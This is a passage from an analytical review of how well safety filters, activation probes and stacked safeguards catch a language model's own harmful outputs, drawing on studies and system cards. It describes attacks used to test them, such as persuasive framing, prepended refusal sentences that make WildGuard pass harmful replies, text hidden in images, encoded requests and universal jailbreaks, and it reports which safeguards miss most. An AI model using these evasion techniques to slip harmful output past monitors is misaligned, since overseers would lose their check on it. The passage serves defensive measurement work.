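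Gemma's activations suggest that something like this happens. Karne measured how strongly each request registered there as harmful, in standard deviations from the level of ordinary prompts. The score for refused requests rose from 3.1 with indirect wording to 4.9 with blunt wording. The score for answered requests stayed between 1.2 and 1.5 across all three wordings, although the blunt figure rests on only 12 requests. Soft wording is therefore apparently not the only reason a request registers as mild.

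### The model's refusal as a rival detector

In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) treat a model's own refusals as a detector and compare other detectors with it. They tested 15 open models and 38 "readers", which are methods for scoring harm from a model's activations.

Their main test set has 2,248 requests, reworded to be misleading about whether they are harmful. The harmful requests use slang, persuasive arguments or jailbreak wrappers, and the harmless ones contain alarming words or the same wrappers. The median model refused 32 percent of the harmful requests and 4.5 percent of the harmless ones.

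Any monitor can catch more harmful prompts by flagging more prompts, so a fair comparison has to hold the number of false alarms equal. For each model, Mishra and colleagues set a reader's threshold so that the reader flagged as many harmless prompts as the model had refused. They then compared the share of harmful prompts each caught.

Let r be the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses, h_ref the share of those refused prompts that the monitor flags, and h_ans the share it flags among the answered ones. The monitor catches r × h_ref + (1 − r) × h_ans of all harmful prompts, and the refusal catches r. Subtracting gives

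gain = −r × (1 − h_ref) + (1 − r) × h_ans

The first term is the loss from refused prompts that the monitor misses, and the second is the gain from answered prompts that it catches. For Latent Guard reading the activations just before the reply, the medians are r = 0.32, h_ref = 0.94 and h_ans = 0.18. The loss is 0.32 × 0.06 = 0.02 and the gain is 0.68 × 0.18 = 0.12, for a net gain of about 0.10. (The median of the gains computed model by model is a little lower, at 0.07.)

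The formula compares the monitor with the model's refusals as if one would replace the other. In use, the model goes on refusing, so a refused prompt that the monitor misses still gets no answer. For an operator, only the second term matters. Suppose a monitor flags half of the refused prompts and 15 percent of the answered ones. With r at 0.32, its gain is −0.06, but it would still block answers to 10 percent of all harmful prompts. It would also add its own false alarms to the model's.

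A reader of a model's activations picks up different things at different points in the text. Latent Guard caught 23 percent of the harmful prompts when it read the activations at the end of the user's request, fewer than the model refused. It caught 44 percent when it read them just before the reply. Mishra and colleagues tested whether the later signal was a judgment of the request or the model's decision, made before the reply, about whether to refuse. They checked whether each model's reader matched its own model's decision on prompts where two models disagreed.

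The statistic is 0 for a score that does not depend on the particular model. It was 0.05 for Latent Guard at the earlier position and 0.42 at the later one, close to the 0.49 for the model's own probability of opening with a refusal. Of the 38 readers, the only ones that clearly beat the refusal at the same false-alarm rate were those that tracked the model's decision.

Such a reader measures the model's decision to refuse, but earlier and on a finer scale. It can catch prompts that the model nearly refused, but it is unlikely to catch one that the model is fully willing to answer. Mishra and colleagues therefore accept Karne's account for readers at the end of the request, but propose that readers just before the reply miss the same prompts as the model because they read the model's decision.

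Separate text filters miss many of the same harmful requests. The test set includes 750 harmful requests wrapped in persuasive arguments. Llama-3-8B answered 366 of them that Llama Guard 3 and both versions of Latent Guard all missed. Gemma-3-12B answered 411 such requests, and Qwen3-8B answered 568.

### When an answer is not a failure

In these figures, a reply counts as an answer if it contains none of the stock refusal phrases on a list. Mishra and colleagues had an outside language model examine 135 such replies to harmful prompts, from three of the models. Only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised replies, or refusals that used phrases not on the list.

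If this sample is typical, fewer than one "answer" in ten is a failure, and a study that equates the two would overstate the failure rate about tenfold. The effect on the miss rate is harder to determine. Of 1,000 answered prompts, 96 would be failures, and the monitor would flag 180 prompts, based on the 18 percent above. Those 180 could include all 96 failures or none of them, so the own-failure miss rate could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

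In a smaller check, Mishra and colleagues read the openings of 12 replies. Latent Guard had flagged each prompt just before the reply, but stock-phrase matching had counted it as answered. Three or four of the replies complied outright. That is a higher proportion than in the audit, so real failures may be more common among flagged prompts, but 12 openings are too few to establish this.

The size of the problem depends on the prompts and on how the study labels replies. Cognetti and Krishnamachari used blunter prompts, and stock phrases misled them far less often. Karne used a language model to label replies and counted a prompt as answered only if a reply gave usable help. Karne also checked whether the answers were harmful for the 344 requests that Gemma refused in the blunt wording but answered in a softer one. Two automatic graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful for 297 of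 these requests, or 86 percent. Human annotators who saw 200 such answers rated 97 percent or more of them harmful.

In Karne's study, "answered" is therefore a reasonable stand-in for "failed", though the judges may share errors. It isn't in the study by Mishra and colleagues, so their figures for answered prompts shouldn't go into a risk calculation as own-failure recall.

### Which part of the system refused?

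Counting refusals in the finished system doesn't avoid these difficulties, because a refusal can come from the filter or from the model. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) show in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that the total can be very misleading. They placed filters in front of models that accept both text and images, and sent 100 harmful requests in each condition. When a filter blocks a request, it replaces the model's reply with a fixed message. Counting that exact message gives the filter's refusals, and a judge can then count the model's own refusals among the rest.

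In one condition, the harmful request appeared as text in a picture. The system refused all 100 requests with one filter and 91 with another. The first filter produced 99 of the 100 refusals. The second filter reads only text and never received the picture, so the model itself produced all 91 refusals.

The filter's share of refusals can also depend on which text the evaluator gives it. Zhang and colleagues sent 100 requests in encoded form and gave WildGuard the encoded text, as a real filter would receive it. WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of the requests and the model refused another 34 to 44, so the filter accounted for 41 to 45 percent of the refusals. When they gave WildGuard the original requests, which no operator would have, it blocked 98 and its share rose to 99 percent.

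The split is necessary for measuring misses but not enough, because the model might have refused everything the filter blocked. Zhang and colleagues point out that the share describes the refusals a system produces rather than the harm it prevents.

WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful requests that the team sent as plain text to Qwen3-VL-8B, but without a filter, that model had given harmful replies to only 3 of them. When the team sent the same requests as pictures, Pixtral-12B gave harmful replies to 60 percent with no filter and to 2 percent behind a filter that reads images. Dividing 2 by 60 gives an own-failure miss rate of about 3 percent. Behind the two filters that read only text, Pixtral-12B gave harmful replies to 59 and 61 percent, so those filters missed essentially everything.

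Subtracting the number of harmful replies with a filter from the number without one can also mislead. When the requests were in pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B gave 6 harmful replies without a filter and 4 with WildGuard in front of it. WildGuard had blocked none of them, so the drop must have come from chance variation in the model's replies or the judge's verdicts. An evaluator needs both the run without a filter and the record of what the filter blocked, matched prompt by prompt.

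### What is known about output filters

Everything so far concerns filters that judge the prompt. An output filter could share the model's weaknesses in another way, through the style of the harmful replies. No experiment here on output filters is comparable to Karne's, but several address parts of the question.

In the flip experiment in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, how often an output filter changed its verdict depended on which model had written the replies. The five output filters changed their verdicts 8.4 percent of the time on average. The researchers labelled 150 of these changes by hand, and in 64 percent of them the verdict went from right to wrong.

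This is weak evidence about misses, partly because the models that wrote the replies presumably produced different numbers of harmful ones. A filter might be steadier on one model's text because that model refused more often. But that can't be the full explanation, because the ranking of the models differed from filter to filter.

The choice of model used to write a filter's training data can also affect its accuracy. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes a filter for finance, medicine and law. When a stronger model replaced the one that had written the compliant replies in the training set, the filter's F1 score on replies rose from 92.7 to 94.5 percent on the paper's own test set and fell slightly on public benchmarks.

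Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found a more specific weakness that comes from training data. The harmless replies in such data often come from models that refuse harmful requests, and the harmful replies from models without safety training. In WildGuardMix, the training data for WildGuard, none of the 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts is labelled "harmful". A filter trained on such data can learn to treat refusal phrases as a sign that a reply is safe.

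To test for this shortcut, the researchers took 282 harmful replies from a public test set and added a sentence to the beginning of each. They tried three refusal sentences, such as "I cannot fulfill your request", and three control sentences, one of which names the capital of France. The table shows, for each kind of sentence, how many replies changed from flagged to passed with at least one of the three.

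| Filter | Recall on the unchanged replies | Flag lost with a refusal sentence | Flag lost with a control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 67% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 74% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 76% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64% | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 81% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | 71% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

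For WildGuard, a single apology with a refusal was enough to produce the full 37.7 percent. Its miss rate on these replies would rise from 33 to about 70 percent. For the larger Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, the effect is barely larger than that of the control sentences. The last filter in the table was trained on Aegis 2.0, which includes a wider variety of safe replies, and shows almost no effect.

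Feng and colleagues inserted the sentences themselves, so their experiment doesn't show how often a guarded model writes such replies unprompted. The audit by Mishra and colleagues suggests that models do write them. Under persuasive framing, 39 of the sampled replies contained a stock refusal phrase, but only 17 were refusals. Replies often began with an apology and then gave partial help. If safety training makes a model's harmful replies more likely to begin this way, it could raise the miss rate of a filter like WildGuard even while it lowers the failure rate.

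A filter matches the writer most closely when a model checks its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested 10 frontier models as monitors of code and of agents' actions. The models often rated an output more favourably when the prompt format implied that they had produced it, for instance by placing it in one of their earlier turns. The bias was strongest for outputs that the model had just produced, and much weaker or absent for outputs by other models or by people. Testing a self-monitoring model on other writers' outputs will therefore often underestimate how much its judgment worsens in use.

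## Do stacked safeguards fail together?

An operator who doubts that one filter will catch a model's failures can put several safeguards around the model. OpenAI lists this approach, called defense in depth, among its core safety principles, as Dung and Mai note. Two studies measured how far the safeguards in a whole stack fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards around two open models, and Yang ran text-matching rules and language-model judges over a collection of dangerous commands.

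### Three meanings of "failing together"

Alotaibi and Ahmed guarded Vicuna-7B, which is easy to attack successfully, and Llama-2-7B, which refuses far more readily. They used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark.

One of the seven safeguards is a text filter, an 8-billion-parameter language model that labels both prompts and replies. Two are linear probes, one on an early layer of the guarded model and one on a middle layer. Two more check the prompt, one for passages to which the guarded model assigns low probability and the other for unusual tokens. The last two change how the guarded model answers. One adds a system prompt that encourages refusal, and the other runs the model on several slightly garbled copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote.

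An automated search attacked each safeguard in turn by adding fluent framing sentences before each request, without changing the request's wording. Because the search adapts to each safeguard, the prompt that gets past one usually differs from the prompt that gets past another. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore separate three quantities.

| Quantity | What the experimenter does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
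| Shared vulnerability | attacks each safeguard separately and compares which requests succeeded | whether an attacker can get the same requests past both |
| Failure on the same prompt | gives both safeguards an identical prompt | whether one prompt defeats both, as the phi identity requires |
| Failure of the assembled stack | attacks all the safeguards at once | what an attacker achieves against the finished system |

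None of these quantities determines the others. An attacker might be able to get every request past each of two safeguards separately, but only with prompts that the other would catch. The first two quantities are easy to confuse, and Alotaibi and Ahmed say they confused them in an earlier version of their paper.

### Two attacks on a model with no safeguard

On Vicuna, the fifteen pairs of safeguards that exclude the text filter have phi values between 0.488 and 0.646. These high values may overstate how much vulnerability the safeguards share. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, so two attacks would often succeed on the same requests even if neither faced a safeguard.

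To measure this, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the bare model three times. Phi between two of these runs averaged 0.620 and ranged from 0.564 to 0.658. Five of the fifteen safeguard pairs exceed the average, by at most 0.026, so they still fall within that range. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that any pair shares a weakness beyond what the model and the requests produce.

Without this control, a phi of 0.6 would have looked like strong evidence of a shared flaw. But most of these safeguards could hardly have produced a different result, because they had almost no effect on the attack. It succeeded on 74 percent of requests with no safeguard and on 72 to 75 percent with five of the six. Comparing any two of those five is therefore much like comparing two attacks on the bare model.

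The text filter cut the attack's success to 3 percent, and its phi with the other safeguards is only 0.014 to 0.110. Such low values don't mean its misses are independent of theirs. The highest phi is between the text filter and the test for improbable passages, where the attack's success rates are 3 and 72 percent. With those rates, phi can't exceed about 0.11, so the two safeguards' misses overlap about as much as they can.

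Much of the association comes from how readily the model answers each request without a safeguard. When Alotaibi and Ahmed held this "difficulty" constant, the average phi of the fifteen pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounts for 71 percent of it. On Llama-2 the average fell from 0.285 to 0.187, so difficulty accounts for only 34 percent. But the attack succeeded on just 15 percent of requests to Llama-2, which makes every correlation for that model noisy. The three estimates of phi with no safeguard ranged from 0.171 to 0.504.

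Controlling for difficulty makes sense when finding out why safeguards fail together, but not when estimating risk. In the covariance formula, p(x) is how readily the model answers a request. If the safeguards also do worse on the requests that the model answers readily, the operator faces the extra risk whatever the cause.

### The text filter's misses on the model's own failures

The same-prompt test comes closest to measuring how often a safeguard misses the harmful outputs of the model it guards. Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 final prompts from eight searches, one against each safeguard and one against the bare Vicuna model. They ran every prompt through the bare model and through each safeguard. The bare model gave harmful replies to 588 of them.

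Alotaibi and Ahmed don't report an own-failure miss rate, but we can calculate one from their counts. The text filter blocked 786 prompts and let 14 through, without changing the model's replies. Of those 14 replies, 11 were harmful, so the filter missed 11 of the model's 588 failures, or 1.9 percent. The same calculation works for every safeguard that blocks prompts or replies without altering them.

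| Safeguard on Vicuna | Share of all 800 prompts passed | Share of the 588 failures passed (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| Test for improbable passages | 100% | 100% |
| Early-layer probe | 100% | 100% |
| Test for unusual tokens | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Middle-layer probe | 96.3% | 96.8% |
| Text filter | 1.8% | 1.9% |

The text filter here passed about the same share of prompts whether or not the model failed on them. Multiplying the model's failure rate by the share of prompts that the filter passed predicts 10.3 harmful outputs, and there were 11. Karne, by contrast, found that filters catch a smaller share of the requests that the model answers.

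The attack probably explains much of the difference. It adds framing around the harmful request but leaves the request unchanged, and the text filter blocks 98 percent of the same requests when they arrive without the framing. The framing changes what the model does, but the filter can still detect the request, so its chance of missing is low on nearly every prompt. Karne softened the request itself, which affected both the model and the filters.

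The test also could have shown only a small difference. Vicuna failed on most of the prompts, so even if all 14 prompts that got past the filter had produced failures, the miss rate would have been only 2.4 percent. The 11 misses are also too few for a precise estimate. Treating the prompts as independent gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 1.0 to 3.3 percent, and the real uncertainty is larger because the 800 prompts are eight versions of the same 100 requests. On the prompts from the search against the text filter itself, the filter missed 3 of 78 failures, or 3.8 percent.

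Another attack used a language model to rewrite the requests themselves. It got harmful replies past the text filter on 19 percent of requests, compared with 3 percent for the first attack, even though it tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts. This result fits the explanation above.

The second attack succeeded on only 22 percent of requests against the bare model, so the filter barely lowered its success rate, to 19 percent. Dividing 19 by 22 wouldn't give an own-failure miss rate, because the two figures come from separate searches, and the search against the filter could discard prompts the filter blocked and try others.

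### A probe that blocked the wrong prompts

On Llama-2, conditioning matters a great deal for one safeguard. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts and passed the other 36 percent. Yet the probe hardly changed which prompts led to harmful replies, since the results with and without it had a phi coefficient of 0.965.

This also gives a lower bound on the own-failure miss rate. The probe can only block, so the harmful replies that get past it are a subset of the bare model's failures, and phi is at the ceiling given earlier. Rearranging the ceiling formula gives a miss rate of at least phi squared, which is 93 percent. Multiplying the model's failure rate by the 36 percent of prompts the probe passes would understate the risk by a factor of at least 2.6.

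Alotaibi and Ahmed's explanation is that the prompts the probe intercepted would have failed anyway. Karne found the same pattern for monitors that read activations, and here it appears in a stack of safeguards under attack.

On Llama-2, the test for unusual tokens blocked fewer prompts than the probe, only 295, but its phi with the bare model was 0.520, so it stopped many prompts that would have made the model fail. If the model failed on 30 percent of the prompts, for example, this test missed about 35 percent of the failures while passing 63 percent of all prompts. An operator judging by block rates would have picked the probe, which was the worse of the two.

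### Attacking the whole stack

With all seven safeguards in place on Vicuna, the attack succeeded on 2.3 percent of requests, close to the 3 percent for the text filter alone. Because the text filter provides nearly all the protection, Alotaibi and Ahmed also removed it and attacked the remaining six safeguards as one system. The attack then succeeded on 57.3 percent of requests, compared with a predicted 47.3 percent, the share of requests on which all six had failed when each was attacked alone.

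Multiplying the six success rates would give 14 percent, not 47.3 percent. Each rate already includes the model's own failure, so the product would count that failure six times.

Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that estimates built from separate measurements overstate how well stacked safeguards work, because they don't account for how the safeguards interact. The warning is sound, but the randomness of the attack could produce much of this gap without any interaction. For example, neither of the two probes blocked any prompt that the search had optimised against it, so the pair should offer no protection. As expected, the attack succeeded on 74.7 percent of requests against the pair and 74 percent against the bare model, but the separate runs had predicted only 67 percent for the pair.

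Two runs against the bare model would give the same wrong prediction. With a success rate of 0.74 and a phi of 0.620, the share of requests on which both succeed is

0.74² + 0.620 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.667

Each run fails on some requests by chance. Counting only the requests on which every run succeeded excludes any request on which even one run failed by chance, whereas an attacker on the real stack needs to succeed only once.

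The effect is larger with six runs. If the difficulty of the requests follows a normal curve on the log-odds scale, as Alotaibi and Ahmed assume, and has the spread they estimated, six attacks on the bare model would all succeed on about 48 percent of requests. With a spread wide enough to reproduce the phi of 0.620, they would all succeed on about 56 percent. A prediction near 50 percent would therefore be unsurprising even if the six safeguards did nothing.

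The directly measured results are a better guide. The attack succeeded on 74 percent of requests against the bare model, 64.7 percent against the best of the six safeguards alone, and 57.3 percent against all six. Adding the other five safeguards lowered the success rate by about 7 percentage points, but the 95 percent intervals for the rates with one and with six safeguards overlap.

The safeguards clearly do interact on harmless prompts, which involve no random search. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60 of 100 prompts were refused by at least one of them. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard refused alone. The model without safeguards refused 8.

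A fair comparison between a stack and a single filter uses the same false-alarm rate for both. Of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only in softer wording, Karne's best single filter missed 153 and the best pair missed 108. But the pair flagged 1.8 percent of ordinary prompts, while the single filter flagged 1 percent. With its threshold set to flag 1.8 percent as well, the single filter missed 116.

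When the whole stack had to stay within 1 percent, no pair of filters that blocked an output if either one flagged it did better than the best single filter. All seven filters together missed 184, because each had to use a stricter threshold to keep the stack within that limit. Of the 21 pairs, 15 missed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

### Rules and judges for an agent's actions

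Yang's stack guards an agent, a language model that can run commands and use other software. Before an action runs, 174 text-matching rules and up to four language-model judges decide whether to allow it. Yang tested the stack on 1,119 written actions, 560 of which it should have blocked.

Multiplying the miss rates of the rules (13.4 percent) and one of the judges (10.5 percent) gives a joint miss rate of 1.4 percent, close to the measured 1.3 percent. Two judges that each missed 10.5 percent, or 59 of 560 dangerous actions, should jointly miss 1.1 percent by the same calculation, but they jointly missed 5.2 percent, or 29 actions. Each judge missed about a tenth of all the dangerous actions but about half of those the other judge missed.

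Yang expresses such results as a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers, each with the stack's typical miss rate, that would produce the joint miss rate observed:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates)

For the two judges, this is ln(0.052) ÷ ln(0.105), or about 1.3, so together they give as much protection as 1.3 independent judges. For the rules and the judge, the result is 2.06. This is slightly more than two because they missed slightly fewer actions together than they would have if their misses were independent.

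The lowest possible value is 1 only when the separate miss rates are equal. If one layer misses 1 percent and another 50 percent, even complete overlap between their misses gives about 1.7 layers, because the better layer's miss rate is already below the typical rate. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible value next to each result.

The results also depend on what counts as a miss. The judges could ask for human review instead of allowing or blocking an action, and one of them did so for 47 of the 560. Its miss rate is 1.4 percent if a request for review counts as a catch and 9.8 percent if it counts as a miss. When these requests count as misses, any two judges are worth 1.22 to 1.44 layers, and the rules plus any one judge are worth 1.86 to 2.09. Judges from different companies overlapped about as much as judges from the same company.

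It is hard to tell how much a layer adds to a stack by measuring it alone. Yang extended the rules to cover more attacks on cloud systems, which lowered their miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent on the stricter count. But any three of the judges caught exactly the same actions with the extended rules as with the original ones, because the judges already stopped the additional actions that the new rules caught. A filter's benchmark recall can likewise improve without lowering the residual risk.

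The near-independence of rules and judges may not hold elsewhere. The rules missed 52.9 percent of the dangerous actions in a collection about cloud services and infrastructure, which they weren't designed for. On another team's collection of risky code, the rules and the judges were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence. No one tried to evade the rules, either, but an attacker who knew them could word an action so that none matched.

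Yang's joint miss rates also aren't own-failure miss rates, because people and language models wrote the actions as test cases. No agent proposed them during a task, and each counts once, however often a real agent would attempt it. Measuring an own-failure miss rate would mean replacing the first layer with the agent itself and finding the share of its proposed dangerous actions that the judge passes. Yang didn't test this, but if agents tend to propose the actions that a similar model would approve, the judge's miss rate could rise as steeply as it did between Yang's two judges, from a tenth to a half.

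### Do language models share their mistakes?

Research on ordinary test questions suggests that the overlap between Yang's judges is part of a wider pattern. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random choice. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Such agreement was more common between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

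*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trend among 130 models, with more capable models making more similar mistakes. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend. The paper's measure counts only agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would produce by chance. For example, two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82 percent of questions by chance.

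Kim and colleagues' measure doesn't work for filters. A multiple-choice question has several wrong answers, but a filter can miss in only one way, so two filters that both miss always "agree". A stack's risk depends on how often both filters err on the same item, which this measure leaves out. Goel and colleagues' measure does work for filters. For Yang's two judges it is 0.43, the same as their phi, because the judges err equally often.

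A stack of more capable models can be safer even if their mistakes are more similar, because they also make fewer mistakes. Two filters that each miss 10 percent of harmful outputs, with a phi of 0.3, jointly miss 3.7 percent. If better versions each miss 5 percent, with a phi of 0.5, they jointly miss 2.6 percent. The joint miss rate falls by a factor of about 1.4, much less than the factor of four expected if the filters' misses were independent.

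Adding models to a panel helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation (phi) between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed didn't remove the shared errors.

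The closest parallel to a filter missing its own model's failures is a model that grades answers without an answer key. Kim and colleagues point out that such a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Goel and colleagues found that all nine of their judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 percent of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 percent, compared with 41 percent for the small Qwen model).

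These studies show that choosing a filter from a different company than the guarded model doesn't make their errors independent, but they can't show how closely a filter's misses follow the model's failures. A model usually answers a chemistry question wrongly because it lacks the knowledge, whereas a model that gives harmful instructions may well be able to recognise them as harmful and give them only because its training to refuse failed. A filter built on the same model could easily catch that output. Shared gaps in knowledge should matter more when recognising the harm takes expertise that both lack, as with a dangerous drug dose in an otherwise ordinary medical answer.

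## Which failures should the sample represent, and which do developers use?

To measure how often a filter misses harmful outputs, an operator needs a sample of them to test it on. Developers use public benchmarks, synthetic data, conversations with red-teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix it) and production traffic (real users' conversations).

### What each source can support

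| Source of failures | Population that the miss rate describes | Claim that it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | the benchmark's prompts, usually with other models' outputs | one filter beats another on these items |
| Synthetic data | whatever the generating model writes when given a policy | the filter recognises the kinds of harm that the policy names |
| Red-team conversations with the guarded model | what people of a certain skill can get out of the model in a certain time | people like these would get past the filter this often |
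| Production traffic | what users asked for in the period sampled | this many harmful outputs will reach users if use stays the same |

Results on public data may not carry over to production. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set two of Anthropic's filter systems to refuse 0.1 percent of the conversations in WildChat. In production, one refused 0.073 percent of queries, nearly twice the other's 0.038 percent. These are refusal rates, not miss rates, and the two systems guarded different Claude models.

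Synthetic test cases can cover harms that no user has asked for yet, but the developer decides how often each harm appears. Anthropic also trains its classifiers on synthetic data, generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. A test on more data from the same generator would mostly measure how well the classifiers had learned the generator's output. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic benchmarks can overfit to a limited set of cases.

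Red-team conversations contain the guarded model's own failures, but which ones testers find depends on their skill, time and instructions, and on whether the filter was running. Testers who see their attempts blocked will look for something that passes, so the filter will miss a larger share of the failures they find.

Production traffic contains everyday harms in their real proportions, but harmful replies are rare in it. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model of July 2026, OpenAI had the model rewrite the last reply in a sample of past conversations between users and the older GPT-5.5, then graded the new replies automatically. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, about 8.6 in 100,000 replies would violate the company's harassment policy. At that rate, finding 100 violations takes more than a million replies. The sample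 also leaves out conversations with images and users who don't let OpenAI use their data. Still, the harmful replies found this way are very good material for testing a filter, because the new model wrote them in response to real users' prompts.

The right population to sample depends on the harm. Each harassing message does its own damage, so a sample for harassment should weight failures by how often they occur in production. For biological weapons, OpenAI expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, and is less worried about a single response getting past one layer of defense. Few if any ordinary users are attempting this, so a sample of failures from ordinary use provides little evidence about someone who is.

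The miss rate per output also isn't enough to estimate how often such an attacker succeeds. Suppose the filter misses a fifth of the harmful outputs and the attacker needs five of them. If the misses were independent, all five would get through one time in 3,125. If the attacker has one technique that either always works or never does, all five would get through one time in five. This is why OpenAI and Anthropic put so much effort into finding "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests.

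### The published figures

OpenAI's figures below come from its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), its ChatGPT agent card (July 2025) and its GPT-5.6 card. Anthropic's come from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) and the successor paper by Cunningham and colleagues. "Attack success" is the share of attempts that got a harmful reply past whatever safeguards were on. CyberGym is a set of cybersecurity tasks.

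| Test | Result | Denominator | Who wrote the prompts | Which model wrote the outputs | Who judged the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini monitor | 98.7% recall | 309 unsafe conversations | red-teamers | not named | red-teamers, beforehand |
| ChatGPT agent monitor | 83.8% recall | harmful items in a deliberately hard set | partly people with successful jailbreaks | not named | biology experts, by hand |
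| GPT-5.6 monitoring system | 94.8% recall in biology, 80.6% in cybersecurity | high-risk items in a mixed set | users, plus synthetic cases | not named | experts and OpenAI staff |
| GPT-5.6 Sol under one universal jailbreak | 83.0% success without blocking, 10.0% with it | CyberGym tasks | the benchmark, plus an automated attacker | GPT-5.6 Sol | the benchmark, by whether the task was solved |
| Anthropic's first classifiers | 14% attack success without them, 0.5% with them | sampled red-team prompts | red-teamers | a safety-trained Claude model | language models using a rubric |
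| Anthropic's activation probe | 1.4% attack success | about 7,000 red-team exchanges | red-teamers whose work never entered training | Claude | language models using a rubric |

The April 2025 test of the o3 and o4-mini monitor collected unsafe conversations before applying the monitor, which is the right order. Red-teamers spent about a thousand hours on biological risks and flagged 309 conversations as unsafe. OpenAI then simulated the monitor's blocking on those conversations and found that it missed 4, or 1.3 percent. With so few misses, the 95 percent interval is roughly 0.4 to 3.3 percent, even if the conversations are independent. The result is close to the monitor's miss rate on the models' own harmful outputs, but as OpenAI points out, the simulation leaves out attackers who try something new after a block.

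Three months later, recall for the ChatGPT agent monitor was 83.8 percent. OpenAI had built the new test set to be hard, so this doesn't show that monitoring got worse. The set included borderline cases and successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. Suppose half of a test set is old misses, and the new monitor catches 70 percent of those and 98 percent of the rest. Its recall would be 84 percent, but it would catch a much larger share of the failures in an unselected sample. Such a set can show whether the monitor now catches failures it used to miss, but the miss rate on it doesn't describe any group of users.

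OpenAI tested the agent's own safety training on other prompts. The agent gave an unsafe answer to 12.1 percent of challenging prompts from red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, and to 3.1 percent of a filtered sample of risky prompts resembling production traffic. OpenAI describes these as the cases where the other safeguards are needed. The monitor should be scored on these cases, but its 83.8 percent catch rate comes from the separate hard set. OpenAI doesn't multiply the 12.1 percent by the monitor's 16.2 percent miss rate, which would give a residual risk of 2.0 percent. That calculation would combine two different populations and assume that the monitor's misses are independent of the agent's failures.

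The measurement seems feasible. In an account of its work with government testers, OpenAI says that it gave the UK AI Security Institute versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and that it turned off selected safeguards so the testers could probe parts of the system separately. With the same access, a developer could collect the model's failures and then run the filter on them.

### What the GPT-5.6 figures cover

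The test set for the GPT-5.6 monitors combines borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from production, conversations that OpenAI's investigators want the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour not yet seen in production. The recall of 94.8 percent in biology and 80.6 percent in cybersecurity therefore depends on how many of each kind OpenAI included. Readers could weight the kinds to suit a particular risk claim if they had the recall for each, but the published table gives only the combined figures, without the number of cases.

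It is also unclear which guarded model the figures describe. The production cases presumably came from earlier models, since OpenAI published the figures at launch. GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes, and only the larger two, Sol and Terra, have classifiers that read the model's activations. OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each model but reports one recall per domain for the whole family.

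The table reports the check on prompts and the check on replies separately. In cybersecurity, the prompt check caught 74.9 percent of cases and the reply check caught 79.8 percent. The overall figure, 80.6 percent, is higher than either, so it can't be an average and presumably counts a case as caught if either check flagged it. If all three figures cover the same cases, independent checks would together have missed 5.1 percent, but these missed 19.4 percent. Adding the prompt check to the reply check raised recall by less than one percentage point. In biology, independent checks would have missed 1.3 percent, but these missed 5.2 percent.

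OpenAI also reports an "early" recall of 93.5 percent for its safeguards on "key prompts" from red-teamers who attempted six new biological tasks. The tasks stand in for threats that would need a more capable model than GPT-5.6. This is a sensible way to prepare for future users and models, but the recall figure counts prompts rather than harmful outputs.

The CyberGym test comes closest to measuring a miss rate for GPT-5.6 Sol itself. OpenAI ran the same tasks under the same jailbreak with blocking off and on, and the scores were 83.0 and 10.0. Dividing the second by the first gives a miss rate of about 12 percent, if the tasks solved with blocking on are among those solved without it. This rate counts whole tasks. A task can take hundreds of steps, and a filter can stop it by catching one of them, so the filter's miss rate on single steps could be much higher than 12 percent.

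### What Anthropic's figures cover

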